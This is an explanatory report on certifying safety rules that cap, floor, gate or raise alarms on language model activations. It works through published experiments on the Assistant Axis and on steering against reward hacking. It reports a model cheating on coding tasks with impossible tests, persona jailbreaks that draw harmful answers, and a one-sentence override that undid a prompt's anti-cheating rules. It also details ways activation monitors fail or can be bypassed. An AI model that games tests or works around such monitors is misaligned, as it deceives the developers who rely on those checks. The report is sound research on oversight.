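# Certifying threshold-triggered interventions on model activations when deployment inputs differ from test inputs

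## Threshold rules on a model's internal activations

A threshold rule is a safety measure that computes a number from the internal state of a running neural network, and changes or stops the computation only if that number crosses a fixed value. Most work on such rules concerns large language models. A rule may suppress an internal signal associated with cheating on a task, or cut off an answer to someone planning a cyber-attack. Google uses cyber-attack detectors of this kind in its public Gemini models, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiments that informed them.

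Certifying a threshold rule means stating what it guarantees and under what assumptions. Some guarantees follow from the rule's arithmetic and hold for any input. Others concern how often the rule acts, or how often it fails to act when it should, and the evidence for those comes from test data. Certification is difficult mostly because deployment inputs differ from test inputs.

### The residual stream and directions in it

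A language model turns each token (a word or fragment of a word) into a vector (a long list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In Gaperon, the model that *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) studies, the vectors have 4,096 entries and the stack has 32 layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on one token's vector at a time. Both parts add their output to the vector they received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, a linear map turns the sum into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to pick its next token. Because the layers add to the stream, a change made halfway up the stack stays in the sum that all later layers take as input, which is why it is worth intervening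 there.

An activation is the vector for one token at one layer; call it h. Many properties of a text, such as whether it asks for something dangerous, correspond at least roughly to a position along some direction in the space of activations. A direction is a vector v of length one, and the projection of h onto v is

p = v · h = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ + … + v_d h_d,

a single number for how far h extends along v.

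Researchers usually find v by contrasting two sets of examples. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) did this for reward hacking, in which a model raises its score on a task by means the developers did not intend. They used transcripts of Qwen3.5-27B working on programming tasks with deliberately broken tests, which it could pass only by cheating. A second language model labelled the passages about hacking and those where Qwen openly declined to hack. The researchers computed a direction for each set of passages and subtracted the declining direction from the hacking direction.

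A linear probe is the trained version of the same idea. It computes w · h + b, where training on labelled examples sets the weights w and the offset b, and often applies a sigmoid function to get a number between 0 and 1. Because the sigmoid is always increasing, a threshold on its output is equivalent to a threshold on w · h + b. A rule with a linear score divides the space of activations with one flat boundary and acts on everything on one side.

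### Caps and floors

Constant steering, the simplest use of a direction, has no threshold. It adds the same multiple of v to every activation, h′ = h + s·v, which shifts every projection from p to p + s. This changes the model's behaviour on every input, including those where the change is unwanted. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (Ferrando de las Morenas, Suau and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a vector for the concept "pear", which brings pears into the output whatever the prompt is about. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) found that the vector that made their models refuse harmful requests also made them refuse harmless ones.

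A cap edits only the activations whose projection exceeds a threshold t, and removes exactly the excess:

h′ = h − max(0, p − t)·v, so that p′ = min(p, t).

A floor raises the projections that are too low:

h′ = h + max(0, t − p)·v, so that p′ = max(p, t).

Meek and colleagues write both operations in this form and apply them at layer 35 to every token the model generates while reasoning. They put the cap on the hacking direction and the floor on a direction for references to a written list of principles against reward hacking. The floor is meant to introduce these references where they would otherwise be absent.

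Whether a rule is called a floor or a cap depends on which way v points, since a floor at t along v is the same operation as a cap at −t along −v. The literature uses these terms loosely. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) uses "activation capping" for an operation that keeps a projection from dropping below a minimum, which is a floor.

A two-dimensional example shows how a cap works. Let v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let t = 2.5. The activation h = (4, 2) has projection 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, which exceeds the threshold by 1.5. The cap subtracts 1.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.9, 1.2) and leaves h′ = (3.1, 0.8), whose projection is 1.86 + 0.64 = 2.5. The component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) stays at −2.0. Another activation, (1, 2), has projection 2.2, so the cap leaves it unchanged. Constant steering with s = −1.5 would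 have the same effect on (4, 2), but it would also move (1, 2) to (0.1, 0.8), reducing its projection to 0.7 even though it was already below the threshold.

A cap barely changes a projection that is just above its threshold. If the threshold is 2.5, a projection of 2.51 is reduced by only 0.01, so a cap that fires on the wrong token can have almost no effect.

### Gates

In a gate the score decides only whether a separate intervention happens:

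h′ = h + α·v if the score exceeds t, and h′ = h otherwise.

The vector v need not be related to the score, and the strength α is the same however far the score exceeds the threshold. A gate that fires by mistake therefore adds v at full strength.

An early example is conditional activation steering (CAST), the method that Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses a behaviour vector v that induces refusal and a condition vector c that stands for a class of prompts. To build c for harmful prompts, they generated 4,050 harmful requests across 45 categories and paired each with an ordinary instruction from Alpaca, a public collection. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt and took the axis along which these averages varied most. The condition compares an activation with its own projection onto c:

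sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, where proj_c h = ((c · h) / (c · c))·c

and sim is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors. Since proj_c h is a multiple of c, the left-hand side is just the absolute value of the cosine between h and c. (In practice Lee and colleagues apply a tanh function to the projection first, so the identity is exact only for the formula as printed.)

A grid search picks the layer, the value of θ and the direction of the inequality that maximise the F1 score, which is high when a rule fires on many of the harmful prompts and few others. For the model Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose layer 7 and a gate that fires when the similarity is *below* 0.048. On 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts from outside the training data, the gate raised the model's refusal rate from 19.3% to 83.3% for harmful prompts and from 1.0% to 2.4% for harmless ones. Refusal rates can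 differ from firing rates, because the model refuses some prompts without the gate and may not refuse when the gate fires. The harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless training prompts, so the test was very close to the calibration data.

Descriptions of CAST differ on how often the gate is checked. In *C-ΔΘ* (2026), which uses the official code, the check runs only while the model processes the prompt, so the gate opens for the whole response or not at all. In *GAPS*, Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026) write the same condition as a function of the activation at each generated token. Error rates would therefore be measured per response for the first version and per token for the second.

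GAPS itself is a gate that works neuron by neuron, where a neuron means one coordinate of the activation. CAST, once it fires, adds all of v. GAPS adds only some entries of v, and uses two tests to choose them. Before deployment it discards the coordinates that carry no reliable information about the unwanted behaviour. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random example of one kind scores above a random example of the other, for which 0.5 means no information. With 700 examples of each kind, only coordinates with an AUROC outside roughly 0.39 to 0.61 survive. Then, at each generated token, GAPS steers a surviving coordinate only if its current value is more probable under a bell curve for the unwanted examples than under one for the wanted examples. If the two curves have equal spread, this is a plain threshold halfway between their means: for means of 0.2 and 0.8 it sits at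 0.5. (With unequal spreads the condition picks out an interval, or everything outside one.) The full update is

h′ = h + α·g(h)·(m_sep ⊙ m_post(h)) ⊙ v,

where g is the outer gate, for instance CAST's, m_sep and m_post are lists of zeros and ones from the two tests, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

On Gemma-3 4B, 6.52% of continuations were toxic without steering, 3.70% with CAST, and 2.14% with CAST and GAPS together. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, were almost the same for the two steered versions (0.570 and 0.569, against 0.586 without steering). The gain looks real, but anyone who wants a certificate would have to certify a rule with a threshold for every surviving coordinate, all estimated from one set of examples. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues drop the threshold. They scale the intervention at each token by a probe's output between 0 and 1, so their method acts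 at least slightly on every token.

### Alarms

An alarm stops or reroutes the output without changing the activations. Kramár and colleagues compute a probe's score from the activations of a whole prompt and, if it exceeds the threshold, run a mitigation instead of letting the model continue. They also test a cascade with two thresholds. A prompt that scores at or below the lower threshold goes through, a prompt at or above the upper one counts as an attack, and a separate, more expensive language model classifies anything in between. The cascade called the expensive model on fewer than 10% of prompts and missed fewer attacks than that model did alone, although the error bars were wide.

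An alarm can interrupt hours of work when the model is an agent, meaning that it carries out tasks over many steps and with tools. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) addresses this setting, where an alarm may halt the agent's run or bring in a human, and every needless interruption wastes someone's time.

### Where the threshold comes from

The geometry does not determine the threshold t, so a developer has to set it from the scores of a sample of inputs, most simply as a percentile. Suppose the developer scores 1,000 harmless responses and sets t to the 990th score in ascending order. The rule then fires on the ten highest-scoring responses, or 1% of the sample. This choice of t guarantees the 1% whatever the scores are, so it is not a finding about the rule.

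Lu and colleagues set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the projections from 912,000 responses, after also trying the 1st, 50th and 75th. Other methods use two groups of scores. Meek and colleagues plot the projections of hacking tokens against those of other reasoning tokens and try several values that separate them. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets the threshold at the midpoint between the tails of two distributions. Kramár and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of error rates on validation data, with the heaviest weight on false alarms in benign traffic, and test the result on prompts from other distributions.

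Each recipe uses a sample to compute a threshold t, and the rule keeps only t. The sample represents a calibration distribution, but the deployment distribution depends on the model's users. If deployment prompts tend to score higher than the sample did, a rule with the same t fires on more than 1% of them.

### The four outcomes

For any one unit, the rule fires or does not, and the unit is harmful or is not.

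| | Harmless unit | Harmful unit |
|---|---|---|
| Rule fires | false firing | correct firing |
| Rule does not fire | correct pass | miss |

The false firing rate is the number of false firings divided by the number of harmless units. The miss rate is the number of misses divided by the number of harmful units. For a rule that fires above t, raising t never increases the false firing rate and never decreases the miss rate. The table counts firings, and a correct firing does not mean that the intervention worked.

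The share of a rule's firings that are mistakes depends on how common harmful requests are, even though the false firing rate and the miss rate do not. If 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, a rule with a false firing rate of 1% and a miss rate of 20% fires on 99 harmless requests and 80 harmful ones, so more than half of its firings are mistakes.

A unit is the thing counted, whether a token, a response, a conversation or a task. Gao calculates how much the choice of unit can matter. Suppose a rule has a 5% false firing rate per check, a harmless task involves ten independent checks, and one firing interrupts the task. Then the rule interrupts 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of harmless tasks. Without assuming independence, the figure can be anywhere from 5% to 50%, so even unlimited data on single checks can't determine the rate per task.

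Papers on probes often report only the AUROC, which averages over all possible thresholds and so doesn't give the false-firing rate or the miss rate at the threshold in use. In Gao's test on high-stakes prompts, a monitor that combined activations with features of the visible text reached an AUROC of 0.957, but at the threshold meant to keep false firings within 5%, it missed 36% of the high-stakes prompts.

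### Three kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the calibration and deployment distributions. The inputs, the relation between score and harm, or the model itself can change, and real cases often combine these changes.

Mathematics problems show how different inputs can make the gate misfire. *AlphaSteer* (2025), which proposes a competing method, reports that models under CAST scored 0% on two standard sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. It attributes these scores to CAST's condition. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, most of the mathematics prompts fell on the side of the threshold where the gate fires, so the model refused to solve them. The prompts were as harmless as Alpaca's but lay in a different region of activation space. A shift like this can at least be detected by counting how often the gate fires.

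A rule's firing rate can stay the same even when the relation between score and harm changes. Lu and colleagues had Qwen 3 32B play one of 275 characters, measured how far its activations were from those of its usual assistant persona, and then asked it for something harmful. Distance from the assistant persona correlated moderately with harmful answers (r between 0.39 and 0.52). But "angel" and "demon" were at a similar distance, and the demon gave harmful answers more often. If users switched from asking for angels to asking for demons, a rule based on this distance would fire about as often, but harmful answers would be more common at the same score.

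The model can also change while the rule stays fixed. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models, froze them, and tested them again after routine updates. Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision, lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. That figure rose to 43% after fine-tuning (further training) with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, and to 54% when the fine-tuning ran on a quantized model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) finds the same difference between quantization and fine-tuning, with losses of roughly 0.08 to 0.10 on Qwen2.5-3B after training on refusals. The two papers agree less on which probes are fragile. The losses in the second paper came from probes on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts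 that resemble each other, but Duan's XSTest probes were the most stable of the four kinds tested.

All these figures may understate the problem for a threshold rule. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and so does the AUROC, but a rule with a fixed threshold t fires more often.

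## What a safety certificate for a threshold rule could claim

A developer who calls a threshold rule safe could mean that the rule keeps an internal quantity in range, that it rarely acts on harmless requests, or that the model does little harm while the rule is running. These claims require different evidence, and a rule can satisfy one and fail another.

### Five claims

Separated out, there are five:

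- The range claim: after the rule has acted, the score lies on the permitted side of the threshold. For a cap this means p′ ≤ t.
- The false-firing claim: the rule fires on at most a stated share of harmless units.
- The miss claim: the rule fails to fire on at most a stated share of harmful units.
- The side-effect claim: the rule does no harm of its own when it fires.
- The total-harm claim: with the rule running, the probability that a unit ends in harm is below a stated level.

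The range claim applies only to caps and floors, where the arithmetic of the edit ensures it for every input. The other four claims are about how often something happens, so each is true or false for a particular population of inputs, which the certificate has to specify.

A certificate also has to define harm. Suppose an alarm halts an agent's run unnecessarily. This causes no harm if harm means a dangerous action, but it does if harm includes lost work. Under the second definition, the side-effect claim is false for that alarm from the outset.

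### Where the remaining harm comes from

When a unit ends in harm despite the rule, the rule either fired on it or did not:

P(harm) = P(harm and no firing) + P(harm and firing).

To connect this with error rates, call a unit harmful if it would end in harm without the rule. Let π be the share of harmful units in deployment, m the miss rate and f the false firing rate. Two more quantities describe what happens after the rule fires. The residual rate q is the share of harmful units that still end in harm although the rule fired on them. The side-effect rate s is the share of false firings that turn a harmless unit into a harmful one. Then

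P(harm) = πm + π(1 − m)q + (1 − π)fs.

The term πm is the harm where the rule did not fire. It has no further factor because the model then runs as if there were no rule, so every missed harmful unit ends in harm. The other two terms make up the harm where the rule did fire. (This counts a rude answer and a recipe for a weapon alike. A developer who wants to weight outcomes by their cost can split the expected cost in the same way.)

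In the earlier example, 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful, and the rule misses 20% of them and fires on 1% of the harmless ones. If a quarter of the harmful requests it fires on still get a harmful answer, and 2% of its false firings cause some harm, then 20 harmful outcomes come from missed requests, 20 from firings that fail to prevent a harmful answer, and about 2 from the 99 false firings. The total is 42 harmful outcomes in 10,000, or 0.42%, compared with 1% without the rule.

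Subtracting P(harm) from π gives the benefit of the rule, which is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes:

π − P(harm) = π(1 − m)(1 − q) − (1 − π)fs.

In the example, the rule prevents a net 58 harmful outcomes per 10,000 requests, but this benefit can turn negative when harmful requests are rare. If only one request in 10,000 were harmful, the rule would prevent 0.6 harmful outcomes per 10,000 requests and cause 2. Total harm would be 0.024%, so a certificate that it is below 0.1% would be true, even though switching the rule off would reduce it to 0.01%. A certificate for total harm should therefore also include the total without the rule.

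### Why the other claims do not imply low total harm

Each of the first four claims can be true while nearly all the harm remains. For the range claim, suppose the earlier two-dimensional cap, with v = (0.6, 0.8), is applied to a model that answers harmfully whenever the component along the perpendicular direction (−0.8, 0.6) exceeds 1. The cap brings every projection onto v to t or below, so the range claim is true, but harmful answers are exactly as frequent as before because the cap never changes the perpendicular component.

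A rule whose threshold is so high that it never fires has a false firing rate of zero and a miss rate of 100%, so P(harm) = π.

A gate that fires on every input misses nothing, but if the vector it adds makes no difference to the answers, q = 1 and P(harm) is again π. If the vector makes some harmless answers harmful, P(harm) rises above π.

An example for the side-effect claim is an alarm that never does damage by stopping an output but fires on only one in a hundred harmful requests. Total harm is then 0.99π.

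All four claims can be true without any reduction in harm. A cap could fire on every harmful request and no harmless one, and have no side effects, while the model still reaches the harmful answer by another route. The range claim would then hold and m, f and s would all be zero, but P(harm) would equal π because q = 1. None of the four claims limits the residual rate, so a certificate about total harm needs separate evidence about that rate.

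How much that evidence matters depends on the kind of rule. If an alarm blocks an answer before anyone receives it, q is zero by design, and the miss rate matters most. Because a cap acts token by token, its miss rate per response can be nearly useless. A cap that fired independently on 1% of tokens would fire at least once in about 99% of responses with 500 tokens. It would miss almost no harmful responses, but it would also fire on almost every harmless one. Nearly all the remaining harm would occur in responses where the cap had fired.

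### The usual argument for a cap

The argument that leads from a cap to low total harm has four premises:

1. The direction tracks the harmful behaviour.
2. Leaving the permitted range causes the behaviour.
3. Clamping the projection prevents the behaviour.
4. The tests represent use.

Labelled examples can establish whether a direction tracks a behaviour, at least in the population they come from, but not whether a high projection causes it. If the projection doesn't cause the behaviour, clamping it won't prevent the behaviour. Even if a high projection is a cause, it may not be the only one. A model that can reach a harmful answer through two mechanisms may still give that answer after a clamp blocks one of them.

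A developer can estimate P(harm) directly for a set of prompts by running the model on them with and without the clamp and counting the harmful answers. The argument for those prompts then doesn't depend on tracking or causation, but both matter again when the prompts change. There is some reason to expect the clamp to work on untested prompts if it works by removing a cause of the behaviour, but much less if it works by accident.

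Two published experiments, one with a floor and one with a cap, took this shortcut and also collected some evidence on the other premises.

### A floor on the Assistant Axis

To construct the Assistant Axis, Lu and colleagues collected 1,200 responses for each of 275 characters and averaged the activations. The axis is the average activation of the default persona minus the average over the characters that the model fully played, so a higher projection means a more assistant-like response. They applied the floor at 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B (46 to 53) and at 16 of the 80 layers in Llama 3.3 70B (56 to 71).

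They had to intervene at several layers at once to see a useful effect. The range claim is just as true of a floor at a single layer, so it may hold even when the intervention has little useful effect.

The evidence for tracking is a correlation of 0.39 to 0.52 between Qwen's projection while it played a character and the rate of harmful answers it gave afterwards. The projection therefore accounts for only 15% to 27% of the variance in that rate. The correlation comes from 2,750 openings, each followed by 440 different harmful questions. Openings at the assistant end very rarely led to harmful answers, while distant ones sometimes did. This pattern favours a floor, which moves activations towards the end where harm was rare. But the correlation can't establish whether an activation moved there by an edit behaves like one that arose there without one.

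Steering experiments provide evidence about whether distance from the assistant persona causes harmful answers. When Lu and colleagues added a constant push towards the assistant persona, the models gave far fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training). A push in the opposite direction raised the rate only slightly. Distance from the persona may therefore be a weak cause of harm, or the rate may have had little room to rise, since the jailbreaks already succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model.

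The test of the floor used 1,100 pairs of a persona jailbreak and a harmful question, drawn from 44 categories of harm. The best settings cut harmful responses by nearly 60%. (A summary on Anthropic's website, *Assistant Axis*, gives a reduction of roughly 50%.) If the starting rate was between 65.3% and 88.5%, a cut of 60% leaves 26% to 35% of the jailbreaks working. The first counterexample above therefore occurs in a real model, since the range claim held for every prompt at every layer with a floor, and some 40% of the harmful responses remained.

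Lu and colleagues also repeated the experiment with the main axis of variation among the characters, whose cosine similarity with the Assistant Axis is above 0.71 at the middle layer. A floor along this axis was less effective against jailbreaks in both models than one along the Assistant Axis. The range claim applies equally to both directions, since a floor can hold either projection above its threshold.

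To check for lost ability, they used four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Ability tested | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | following instructions | 541 |
| MMLU Pro | general knowledge | 1,400 |
| GSM8k | mathematics | 1,000 |
| EQ-Bench | emotional intelligence | 171 |

They added up the score changes across the four benchmarks and looked for settings that removed the most harm while lowering the scores least. The settings they chose showed no overall loss, and some settings slightly improved a score. Because a gain on one benchmark can offset a loss on another, the sum is more useful for choosing a setting than for certifying one.

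The evaluation used the same jailbreaks and benchmarks to choose the threshold and layers and to measure the result. Reporting the score of the best setting in a sweep tends to overstate its performance. With 1,100 prompts, the standard error of a rate near 30% is about 1.4 percentage points, so the overstatement is probably slight, but a certificate would still need fresh prompts. It would also need a better judge of harm. A language model labelled the responses, and on a sample of 200 it agreed with a human 91.6% of the time. That agreement is high enough to establish a drop of 60%, but not to establish that total harm is below 1%.

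The fourth premise, that the tests represent real use, is the weakest here. All 1,100 prompts are attacks from a single dataset. Without a jailbreak, the models gave harmful answers to the harmful questions only 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. In case studies of longer conversations, including one with a user who becomes suicidal, the floor replaced alarming replies with sensible ones. But these were replays with fixed user messages, and a real user would have reacted to the new replies. None of the models was a frontier model, and none was run as a reasoning model (Qwen's thinking mode was off).

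Lu and colleagues do not report how often the rule fires in ordinary use, and their description supports two very different guesses. Almost all of the 912,000 responses behind their 25th-percentile threshold come from prompts to adopt a character or a trait, which could suggest that ordinary responses rarely fall below it. But they also report that the default assistant's average response lies at about this percentile. If so, and if ordinary responses spread evenly around their average, about half of them fall below the threshold and the floor edits a large part of the model's normal behaviour.

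But their map of the characters puts the default assistant almost at the assistant end of the main axis. Ordinary responses would then lie well above the 25th percentile, and the floor would leave nearly all of them unchanged. Anthropic likewise says the method can leave most behaviour untouched. The two findings may be compatible, because the percentile refers to individual responses, many of them prompted to show particular traits, while the map compares averages for whole characters at a middle layer. We would have to count how often the floor is triggered on ordinary traffic to know which guess is right.

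The unit of measurement adds to the uncertainty, because the figure of 912,000 matches one projection per response, whereas the floor acts on every token. Single-token projections vary more than response averages, so an ordinary response can average above the threshold and still contain many tokens below it.

### A cap on reward hacking

Meek and colleagues had 103 transcripts of Qwen attempting the impossible coding tasks, one per task, and the model had cheated in 42 of them. They used 24 of those 42 to compute the direction and 8 to choose the layer, the thresholds and other settings. Their test set combined the tasks from the remaining 10 with 20 tasks on which the model had not cheated.

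Each of these 30 tasks has two versions. The version with impossible tests measures how often the model cheats, and the original version, with sound tests, measures how often it can still solve the problem. Meek and colleagues ran each version twice, for 60 runs per setting. The "neither" column in the table is the remainder after subtracting the hacks and the honest submissions.

| Cap threshold | Hacked | Submitted honestly | Neither | Solved the original |
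|---|---|---|---|---|
| no cap | 27% | 60% | 13% | 75% |
| 0 | 10% | 67% | 23% | 75% |
| −4 | 5% | 78% | 17% | 77% |
| −8 | 3% | 72% | 25% | 77% |
| −12 | 0% | 75% | 25% | 72% |
| −16 | 0% | 85% | 15% | 73% |

Hacking falls from 16 of 60 runs without a cap (90% confidence interval 18% to 37%) to none of 60 as the threshold gets stricter (0% to 4%), so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance. The intervals are probably somewhat too narrow, because they treat the runs as independent when they are pairs of runs on 30 tasks. The range claim held equally firmly at thresholds of 0 and −16, but the model still hacked in 6 runs at 0.

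The "neither" column shows that the cap's measured effect on harm depends on how harm is defined. The judge does not count a run as honest if the model never submits a solution, or if its last submission is a hack, even one that fails. Some of the 25% in the row for −12 may therefore be failed attempts to cheat. The cap at −12 removed all of the harm if harm means a hack as counted in the second column, but reduced it from 40% to 25% if harm means anything short of an honest submission.

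On the tracking premise, Meek and colleagues found that the projection is volatile shortly before the model cheats. Its maximum over the last stretch of reasoning predicted a hack better than its average did, which is a good reason to clip the peaks. The language model that labelled the hacking passages matched human labels with an F1 score of 0.784.

The researchers examined a confound in the evidence on causation. Passages in which the model decides to cheat and passages in which it declines both tend to come near the end of its reasoning, just before it acts, and this is especially true of declining. The direction away from hacking therefore also points partly towards finishing the task (the cosine similarity between the hacking direction and a separate "approach to action" direction is −0.24). The cap may reduce hacking partly by pushing the model to finish and submit. This helps on an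 impossible task, where the model should submit an honest solution that fails the tests. It might do harm on a hard but solvable task where the model would have succeeded by persisting.

The solve rates show no such damage, but 60 runs are too few to rule it out. The interval around 72% extends down to 61%, so a real loss of ten points would be easy to miss. A cap along another direction, which the researchers found by numerical optimisation, kept hacking about as low (3% or less), but the model solved only 63% to 70% of the original tasks. That difference could also be noise, though it appeared at all three thresholds they tried.

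It is also unclear whether the threshold helped. Constant steering along the same hacking direction, with no threshold, reduced hacking to 0% at a strength of −6 while the model solved 77% of the original tasks. The best result came from constant steering along an optimised direction, with 0% hacking and 82% of tasks solved. The case for a cap here rests on expecting smaller and rarer edits to be safer on inputs outside the test, which these solve rates do not measure.

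Meek and colleagues measured the size of the edits by replaying five transcripts per setting and averaging the push per token, counting tokens the cap left alone as zero. This average combines how often the cap edits tokens with how far it moves them, so moving 1% of the tokens by 10 units gives the same figure as moving all of them by 0.1. They describe the affected fraction as small and predictable but give no number for the share of tokens edited, which a claim about false firings would need.

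Every task in the hacking test was impossible to pass honestly, and a third were included because the model had cheated on them before. The 27% baseline is therefore specific to this test set. In ordinary programming work, most tests are sound, so the model should have less need to cheat and should cheat less often.

The study also did not test the cap under attack. A list of principles in the prompt cut hacking to 2% without intervening on the activations. Most of that reduction disappeared when the supposed owner of the task told the model, in one added sentence, to ignore any rule that stood in the way of passing the tests. Meek and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer steering to prompting. But they tried the added sentence only against the prompt, so how well the cap would withstand it is unknown.

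### Which claims the studies support

| Claim | Lu and colleagues | Meek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Range | holds by construction at the chosen layers | holds by construction at layer 35 |
| False firing | no rate reported | no rate reported |
| Misses | no rate reported | no rate reported |
| Side effects | some support, from four benchmarks | some support, from solve rates |
| Total harm | lower on persona jailbreaks, but still high | much lower on impossible coding tasks |

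A benchmark score gives weaker support for the side-effect claim than it seems to, because it averages over all the problems, including those on which the rule did nothing. If harm means a wrong answer that the model would otherwise have got right, the drop in the score estimates the product of the firing rate f and the average harm per firing s, but not either factor alone. If a rule fires on 1% of benchmark problems and turns half of those answers from right to wrong, the score falls by only half a point, which is easy to miss. If the same rule fires on 40% of requests in deployment and does harm at the same rate per firing, it turns 20% of all answers from right to wrong. A developer could estimate the two factors separately by logging each firing and scoring those problems on their own.

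The total-harm results have a similar gap. Both studies rightly compare the amount of harm with and without the rule, but they do not separate harm that occurred where the rule never fired from harm that occurred even though it fired. These need different remedies. A stricter threshold catches more of the missed units, but it may do nothing for a response that was harmful even with its projection clamped. In that case, the developer may need a different direction, other layers or an alarm that blocks the answer.

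Both experiments ran on open models in a research setting. Anthropic offers a public demo where visitors can chat with a capped model and an ordinary one. Lu and colleagues list using such interventions in production as an open challenge.

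## What a cap guarantees by construction

The range claim holds for every input because it follows from the arithmetic of the edit. The same arithmetic implies slightly more, but all of these guarantees apply only to one vector at one layer.

### The nearest permitted activation

The activations with v · h ≤ t form a half-space, which is everything on or to one side of a flat boundary. When v has length one, a cap moves each activation to the nearest point of this half-space, so it is the smallest edit that makes the range claim true. Suppose p = v · h exceeds t. Moving from h to any permitted activation lowers the projection by at least p − t. Because v has length one, a step can't change the projection by more than the step's own length, so every permitted activation is at least p − t away from h. The capped activation is exactly p − t away.

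A cap also never moves two activations further apart. It doesn't change their perpendicular components, and it changes their projections from p and q to min(p, t) and min(q, t), which differ by no more than p and q did. If a small change to the prompt shifts an activation slightly, the cap can't magnify the shift. A gate can move two nearly identical activations about α apart if they fall on opposite sides of its threshold, because it adds α·v to only one of them.

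Both results hold for floors as well.

### Directions of the wrong length

The formula for a cap misses the threshold if v has some other length L. The projection after the edit is then

v · h′ = p − L²(p − t),

so the excess p − t becomes (1 − L²)(p − t). With L = 0.5, three quarters of the excess remains. With L = 2, an excess of 1 turns into a shortfall of 3, which is a far larger edit than anyone intended. Dividing the correction by L² repairs the formula for any length.

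This mistake is easy to make because the usual methods for finding a direction don't produce unit vectors. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between two averages, and their formula holds the projection at the threshold only if the axis is rescaled to length one. A developer can catch the error by computing v · h′ after each edit and comparing it with t.

### Two caps at once

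Two caps at the same layer can undo each other. Let v₁ = (1, 0) and v₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), both of length one, with both thresholds at 1. The activation h = (1, 3) has projections 1 and 1.8, so the first cap leaves it alone and the second removes an excess of 0.8. The result is

(1, 3) − 0.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (1.48, 2.36).

The activation's projection onto v₂ is now 1, but its projection onto v₁ has risen from 1 to 1.48. In general, removing an excess e along v₂ changes the projection onto v₁ by −e(v₁ · v₂). The caps don't interfere if the directions are perpendicular, but if v₁ · v₂ is negative, the later cap can push the projection onto v₁ back above its limit.

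Applying the first cap again gives (1, 2.36), which exceeds the second threshold by 0.288. Each further round leaves 36% of the previous excess, so the activation approaches (1, 2), where both projections equal 1. A developer can also compute this point directly by solving a small quadratic program for the nearest activation that satisfies both linear constraints.

Meek and colleagues cap activations along the hacking direction and, at the same layer, apply a floor along the direction for references to the written principles. Since a floor along u is a cap along −u, the two edits interfere if the two directions have a positive cosine. A certificate for such a pair has to state the angle between the directions and the order of the edits, unless both edits are computed together.

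### What the later layers can do

The range claim holds at the point where the cap acts, but the next layer then adds its output to the residual stream. If this output has a projection of 0.7 onto v, an activation that enters the layer at t leaves at t + 0.7. The layer can rebuild the component from other parts of the vector or from other tokens. Meek and colleagues cap only the tokens that the model generates while reasoning, so attention in later layers can still bring in uncapped activations from the prompt. Such rebuilding may be one reason Lu and colleagues needed floors at several layers at once.

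Normalisation causes a different problem. Language models usually rescale the vector before each attention and feed-forward part, dividing it by a measure of its overall size. Take two capped activations, both with projection 2.5. If the perpendicular part of the first has length 10, its projection is 24% of the vector's total length. If the perpendicular part of the second has length 1, the figure is 93%. The next layer receives these relative sizes, and a positive threshold puts no useful limit on them. (A threshold of zero does better, because dividing by a positive number can't turn a negative projection into a positive one. Even this can fail in models that also multiply each coordinate by its own learned factor.)

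In a model with 4,096 entries per activation, a cap constrains one direction and leaves the 4,095 perpendicular dimensions unconstrained. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions that distinguish one character from another together explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the variance in ordinary chat responses, depending on the model. They think the rest carries the content and syntax of the response, which would have to include the details of a harmful answer.

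### The non-interference bound

One further guarantee concerns the model's text. It needs no knowledge of the later layers, and it holds for caps, gates and alarms alike.

Suppose the model runs twice on the same prompt, once with the rule and once without, using the same random draws to pick tokens. The rule changes nothing until it first fires, so up to that point the two runs have the same activations, token probabilities and tokens. The outputs can therefore differ only if the rule fires at least once.

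Let φ be the probability that this happens, and let A be any set of outputs, such as all harmful ones. An output can belong to A in one run and not in the other only if the rule fired, so

|P(A with the rule) − P(A without the rule)| ≤ φ.

Sharing random draws doesn't change the probability of any output in either run alone, so the inequality also holds in ordinary use, where the runs don't share draws. Since A can be any set, φ is an upper bound on the total variation distance between the two output distributions, which is the largest difference between their probabilities for any one event. The same argument applies to whole conversations if the user's replies depend only on the visible text and on draws that both runs share.

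The bound covers every property of the output, including ones nobody thought to test. If a rule fires on 1% of harmless responses, it can't make more than 1% of them harmful, rude or wrong, even if the intervention is badly broken. This is the worst case, s = 1, in the earlier formula for total harm.

A developer can also estimate φ before switching the rule on, by logging the unmodified model's scores on a sample of prompts. This works because runs with and without the rule are the same until the rule first fires, so the rule fires on a prompt exactly when the unmodified model's score crosses the threshold. Because φ depends on the inputs, the estimate is specific to the population the prompts came from.

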